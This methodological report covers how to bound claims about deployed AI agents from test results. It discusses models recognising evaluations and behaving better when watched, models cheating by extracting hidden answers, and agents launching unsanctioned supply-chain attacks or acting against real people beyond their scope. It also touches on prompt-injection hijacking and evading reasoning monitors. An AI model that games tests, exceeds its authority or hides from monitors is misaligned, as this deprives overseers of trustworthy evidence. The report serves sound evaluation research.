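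To measure whether a model recognizes a test, some researchers search its written reasoning for mentions of a test, and others show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from one. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen looked for remarks about being tested from six models, both in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions.

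| What the researchers counted | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test (Williams and colleagues) | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mentions an alignment test in its reasoning (Williams and colleagues) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Six models mention a test in their reasoning (Infobae) | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

Measurements of whether a model recognises a test depend heavily on the method. Asking the model directly measures what it can detect, which may be more than it would think about during a task. Relying on its written remarks probably misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 sometimes does this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models differed between test prompts and deployment prompts.

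Newer models generally recognise tests better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sorting 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

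Part of this ability may have little to do with noticing a test. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them. Transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models looked most like real use. They also found that a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another. Comparisons between models are therefore less certain than they appear from the scores.

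### Does recognition change the effect?

An agent's recognition that it is being tested causes a departure from deployment only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Other evidence points to large effects, not all in the direction most people would expect.

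In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models had to respect warnings while they worked. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended heavily on how the models interpreted the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified its purpose, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, which would make ignoring a warning look correct. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

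These gaps differed between models by up to 27.2 points, so they don't cancel out when models are compared. For the models with the largest and smallest gaps, the test would misstate the effect of switching from one to the other by 27.2 points.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the same problem more directly. peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's model Fable a task that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

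| | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

The line announcing the test doubled the newer model's apparent benefit, so the announcement was an effect modifier with a strength of 23 points. If every test episode contained such a clear cue and no deployment episode did, the evaluation would show a 46-point reduction when the reduction in deployment was 23 points. The author calls the results very tentative. They come from one artificial task, and an explicit announcement is a stronger cue than most evaluations give. The models might also have suspected a test without the announcement.

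### Why researchers can't simply adjust for it

Reweighting works poorly for test recognition, because recognition almost always coincides with being in the trial. Suppose the first row of the measurements above describes what the agent itself notices. Then 989 of 1,000 test episodes look like tests and 11 look real, while about 95% of episodes in real use look real. To match that share, each of the 11 would have to count about 86 times, and the 1,000 episodes would be about as informative as 12. In the evaluations where the model recognised every episode as a test, no episodes looked real, so reweighting is impossible and overlap fails completely.

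The problem is milder if recognising a test affects a model's behaviour only when the model says so, since even the most suspicious of Hsu and Arnesen's six models didn't mention a test in 16% of its test attempts. But an analyst who relies on this has to assume that a silent model has noticed nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds about the same level of stated awareness in most of a new model's safety evaluations as in its deployment traffic, but adds that silence isn't evidence that the model is unaware.

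Recognition also comes after the treatment. A newer model may recognise tests that the older one misses, so an analyst who keeps only the unrecognised episodes would compare the two models on different tasks. The cues in the environment are a cleaner modifier, because the tester fixes them before either model starts. The tester can also add or remove cues at random, as peralice did with one line of text.

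Not every cue that makes a model suspect a test biases the result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A model might suspect a test whenever someone asks it to do sensitive research on AI safety. If it would be just as suspicious of the same request from a real user, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to how it would handle that request in deployment. An unrealistic response from a simulated tool can bias the result because it makes the model suspicious only in the test.

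To isolate the effect of the environment, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute took ordinary coding tasks from their own use of an agent and reran them in a simulated environment. They then asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that a careful simulation can remove many cues. However, the real transcripts all came from one model, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the writer's style can affect such judgements.

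The models could still distinguish real use from the institute's main safety tests, which gave the agent an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. But they had no real episodes of the same high-stakes work for comparison, so they couldn't say how much of the suspicion came from the task itself. The test is therefore least able to rule out a difference between testing and deployment in high-stakes work, where such a difference would have the most serious consequences.

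### How much direct evidence is there?

Very few published studies compare the same agent in a test and in real use. The two clearest are one by Williams and colleagues and one by Hsu and Arnesen. Both used OpenAI's models and private records, so outside researchers can't repeat them exactly, and the results may not hold for other companies' agents.

Many organisations don't run formal tests. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case studies had no benchmark set and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. A live comparison, where some users randomly get the new version, avoids the transport problem, but only for those users and that period. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two 15-day live comparisons and cautions that their estimated benefits apply to those windows. One of them measured whether an agent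 recovered from detected misbehaviour, not whether it finished the task correctly. Developers also can't ethically use live trials to learn how often a new agent causes serious harm.

Researchers have only begun to connect agent testing with the statistics of transported effects. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies doubly robust estimation to evaluations in which one AI model grades another. Other papers mainly argue that the connection is necessary. *From More to Better* (2026) says that organisations that simulate users with AI should state the assumptions linking simulated responses to real ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that causal claims about deployment should meet the formal requirements for transporting an effect, and that general evidence of robustness isn't enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes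 a similar case for methods that change a model's internal activity, such as an adjustment that makes it more honest on one set of prompts. It notes that researchers in that area have largely not adopted these tools.

The target population also poses a more basic difficulty, because nobody can list the requests an agent will receive next year the way a health ministry can list its citizens. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that future requests depend on users' choices, the product's design and the model's own replies. A developer can write down a probability distribution for these requests, but the actual requests may not follow it.

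## What would a bounded claim about a deployed agent say?

A bounded claim would give a range for how an agent behaves in a stated target population, along with the assumptions behind the range. Published claims about agents seldom do this, and most describe the risk in words. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and says in its safety overview that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a "low-risk incremental improvement", but only with respect to automated AI research and models that replicate outside human control. Readers can't tell from such wording how often an agent might misbehave in real use, or how much real use would have to differ from the tests for the claim to fail.

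Testing institutes tend to attach more conditions. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and AISI stressed that the results show minimum capabilities rather than upper limits. This is a one-sided bound. If the attempts were independent, 12 successes in 12 imply a success rate on this network of at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

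The 78% success rate doesn't apply to other networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the testers had disabled the model's safeguards, that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and that a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. The success rate against a real organisation could therefore be much lower, even though the model may be capable of more than it showed.

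### A range that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026) came closer to publishing an identified set in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

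| Scoring of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

A run with cheating doesn't show whether Sol could have finished the task honestly, so the honest outcome is missing. Counting every such run as a failure gives roughly the lowest horizon that fits the data, and counting every one as a success gives roughly the highest. These values follow the same logic as worst-case bounds for missing outcomes, though METR doesn't call them bounds. Discarding the runs amounts to assuming that, without cheating, Sol would have done as well on them as on its honest runs at similar tasks, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

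After allowing for sampling error, the data support a horizon of at least 5 hours on METR's tasks. They give no useful upper limit, because 270 hours is far beyond what those tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

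Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, use identified sets explicitly. One of their cases is AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent through the material it reads. Under the published scoring rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another rule, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 resisted attacks best under all five rules they considered, so the data identify the most resistant model but not the full ranking.

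A related paper, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), derives bounds on averages such as customer ratings when many customers leave no rating, and narrows those bounds with information that language models extract from chat transcripts. In both papers, the uncertainty is about results that researchers have already collected. Λ limits how differently an agent might behave once it is in use, which neither paper does.

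### Is Astra more likely than Sol to attack outsiders?

A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people then install. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at AISI of whether OpenAI's models would try this without being asked. The researchers used 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and someone appears to have left internet access on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, about 500 runs for a model tested on all of them. Other AI models simulated the tools and websites, so no attack reached a real person. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

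Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, a difference of 22.9 percentage points. The bounds below are this report's calculations, not AISI's, and apply the likelihood-ratio limit Λ to these two rates.

| Λ | Astra's rate in the target | Sol's rate in the target | Astra minus Sol (points) |
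|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 6.3% | 22.9 |
| 1.5 | 19.5% to 43.8% | 4.2% to 9.5% | 10.0 to 39.6 |
| 2 | 14.6% to 58.4% | 3.2% to 12.6% | 2.0 to 55.3 |
| 3 | 9.7% to 76.4% | 2.1% to 18.9% | −9.2 to 74.3 |

The tipping point for the sign is $\Lambda = \sqrt{29.2/6.3} \approx 2.15$. Allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 1.8 if all 500 runs of each model are independent, and to about 1.4 if five runs of the same scenario carry no more information than one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 32% and 7% from a later round of the same evaluation, which give almost the same tipping point as the original rates.

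Several comparisons suggest that a limit of 2 is too small:

- Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a factor of about 6.4.
- In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It found unsanctioned actions in one of Sol's 35 runs and, by subtraction, nine of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those shares are 2.9% and 21%, against simulated attack rates of 6.3% and 60%. The live count includes milder actions than a complete attack, so the like-for-like gap is probably larger.
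- In the OpenAI evaluation described earlier, Sol's rate of 48% was more than seven times its rate in AISI's simulation. Astra's was zero, and no finite Λ can turn 29.2% into zero.

The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that, with safeguards off, Astra attacks outsiders more often than Sol in simulated exercises like AISI's. It does not support the general claim that Astra is more likely to exceed its authority, or OpenAI's general claim of the opposite.

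As in the running example, the bounds may be wider than necessary, because many differences between test and deployment would move both rates in the same direction. If a classifier blocked 90% of attacks by either model, the rates would be about 2.9% and 0.6%. Astra would still be the more dangerous model and the tipping point would still be 2.15, but the difference between the rates would shrink to 2.3 points. The live-internet rates were lower than the simulated ones for both Sol and Mythos 5, which fits this pattern, but Sol's figure depends on a single run.

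The two models' attack rates may shift by different amounts in real use because Astra seemed to recognise the simulation more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in its written reasoning, Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol. If Astra attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt, its attack rate would fall further than Sol's in real use. Excluding those runs would leave only about one in nine of Astra's. Souly and colleagues still regard the behaviour as concerning, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real.

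### What 300 runs without a failure show

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 300 independent tasks and it never breaks a rule. As in the earlier liver-failure example, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tasks about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives nearly the same figure, 299 tests for a rate of 1%.

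The company now has to allow for differences between the tests and real use. Let $\bar p$ be the upper limit from the tests and $u$ the share of use that resembles none of them. With nothing known about that share, every task in it could involve a violation, so the upper limit for deployment is

$$(1-u)\,\Lambda\,\bar p + u.$$

This report's own arithmetic gives the following limits:

| Assumption about real use | Highest violation rate |
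|---|---|
| Tasks and behaviour match the tests | 1.0% |
| Violations are up to 5 times as probable | 5.0% |
| In addition, 2% of use is unlike any test | 6.9% |

More runs of the same tests reduce only the first term. About 1,500 clean runs would bring the limit down to 3%, but no number of runs could bring it below 2% while 2% of use remains untested. To get below 2%, the company would have to write tests for those uses or block them.

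The largest error in the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues was a factor of about 21. Λ = 5 would not have covered that error, but it would have been enough if their copy of the software environment had been perfect. A company that hasn't checked its test software against the live system should therefore consider a much larger limit. With Λ = 21, the highest violation rate would be about 22%.

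The 300 runs also have to be independent. If they were five runs on each of 60 tasks, and the agent always behaved the same way on the same task, the test would provide only 60 independent observations. The upper limit from the tests would then be 4.9% instead of 1%, and the limit for deployment would be about 26%.

A model can also get a perfect score because it recognizes the test. In the evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never delivered malicious code, while the older Mythos 5 tried to in 60% of runs. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If 500 independent runs without an attack put the upper limit on the attack rate at 0.6%, Λ would have to be 100 to allow for the possibility that Opus 5.5, like Mythos 5, attempts an attack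 in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test.

### A template for the claim

Some researchers have proposed publishing assumptions alongside scores. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, suggest attaching a "BenchmarkCard" to each medical benchmark. They distinguish assumptions that researchers can check using only conversations from assumptions that require data on what happened to users afterwards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, and under which conditions and assumptions. A bounded claim also quantifies how wrong those assumptions could be.

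The table sets out seven parts of such a claim. The right-hand column describes an invented company with 300 clean runs.

| Part | Astra compared with Sol | The invented coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hacking exercises with live internet access and no safeguards | Customers' coding tasks over the next three months |
| Measured covariates | Scenario, tools and wording of the scope | Type and length of task, tools and permissions |
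| Allowed departure | Λ = 2 for each model | Λ = 5 for the tested kinds of task |
| Defence of the limit | Weak, since rates have changed by larger factors between settings | Earlier models' rates changed by at most a factor of 4 between test and use |
| Bounds | Astra's rate is 2.0 to 55.3 points higher | Violations in 0% to 6.9% of tasks |
| Tipping point | Λ ≈ 2.15 for the sign | Λ ≈ 8 for a tolerated rate of 10% |
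| Share of use untested | Unknown, and left out of the bounds | 2%, estimated from an earlier model's records |

The company could claim with 95% confidence that its agent will break a rule in at most 6.9% of customers' coding tasks over the next three months. The claim holds if violations on the tested kinds of task are at most five times as common in customers' use as in the tests, and if other kinds of task make up at most 2% of use.

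The last row of the table can change the conclusion. If just 2% of the target in the Astra comparison resembled none of AISI's scenarios, Sol could be worse than Astra by up to 100 points on that 2%. The bounds would then widen from [2.0, 55.3] to about [−0.04, 56.1], making the sign uncertain.

### Can bounds this wide guide a release?

A company that would tolerate violations in at most 2% of tasks can't justify a full release when the upper limit on the violation rate is 6.9%. Reporting 1% instead would not make the agent safer. The company could release the agent in stages, starting with a small random sample of its customers. If the 6.9% limit is correct, 1,000 tasks would produce at most 69 violations on average, compared with 6,900 from 100,000 tasks.

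The first stage also provides data from the target. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly sampled tasks and find no violations. The upper limit for that group and period is 0.1%, without any assumption linking tests to real use. If reviewers catch only 80% of violations, the limit rises to 0.125%. Allowing Λ = 5 for later customers and updates raises it to 0.6%, still far below the 5% limit from the 300 tests.

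These figures depend on reviewers or monitoring software noticing violations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use and has added controls to detect unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI warns that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning. That warning is based mostly on tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade them. If the monitoring caught only one violation in ten, the limit from the 3,000 tasks would be 1% instead of 0.1%. A company can estimate the detection rate by planting known violations among the sampled tasks, although violations that an agent is trying to hide may be harder to catch than planted ones.

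Another practical advantage of bounded claims is that later data can prove them wrong. If reviewers found violations in 35 of 300 randomly sampled tasks, the rate would almost certainly be above 6.9%, and the company would know it had set Λ or the untested share too low. No comparable result would refute the claim that a model is "better aligned".

### Who chooses the limit?

A developer could reduce the 6.9% to 1.1% by setting Λ = 1.1 and assuming that the tests cover all uses. Publishing the tipping point makes this easier to spot, but the developer also chooses which tests to report. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out independent findings about simulated attacks, although OpenAI's system card described them.

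Outside auditors could set the limit before they see the results and choose some of the tests themselves. Current arrangements give them less independence. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post on Sol because METR had used confidential information. The review didn't change METR's conclusions, but METR cautions that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It also cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

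Auditors also need complete records. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct the published claims for 124 evaluations in a large public collection but could not finish 110 of them because necessary evidence was missing, including 35 that lacked the observations needed to compare models. A developer who wants others to check a bounded claim would have to keep the individual outcomes and scoring decisions as well as the final percentages. AISI's inquiry into Mythos 5 is a better model, since the institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

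### Opponents and rare disasters

An attacker who finds one kind of message that makes an agent misbehave will send only that kind. If such messages made up one in 10,000 test cases, they would be 10,000 times as common among the attacker's messages, and no reasonable Λ based on ordinary customers would cover that shift.

In 2025 a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

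Results like this are lower bounds on what opponents can do, because another team might find a better attack. A bounded claim should therefore report attacks separately from ordinary use and give the tested methods, the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts the system permits. An upper bound on the damage has to come mainly from restrictions on the agent, such as limits on which accounts it can open and how much money it can spend.

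Very rare harms are hard to assess by testing, even without an opponent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to cause serious harm once in 1,000 tasks or once in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower the probability of the worse rate to about 7%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the worse rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms.

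Expert attack campaigns can provide some evidence about whether a model is unsafe. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide when the harm rate is one in 1,000. However, the two percentages are hard to know. If a campaign almost always succeeded against safe models too, its failure would provide almost no information.

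Containment can also reduce the risk. Suppose an agent attempts something catastrophic in at most 0.1% of tasks, and the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which it works, fails in at most 0.1% of tasks. If attempts and sandbox failures are independent, both happen in at most one task in a million. Without that assumption, the limit is one in 1,000, because the agent might make its attempts exactly when it finds a weakness in the sandbox. A developer who claims one in a million should therefore defend the independence assumption in the same way as Λ.
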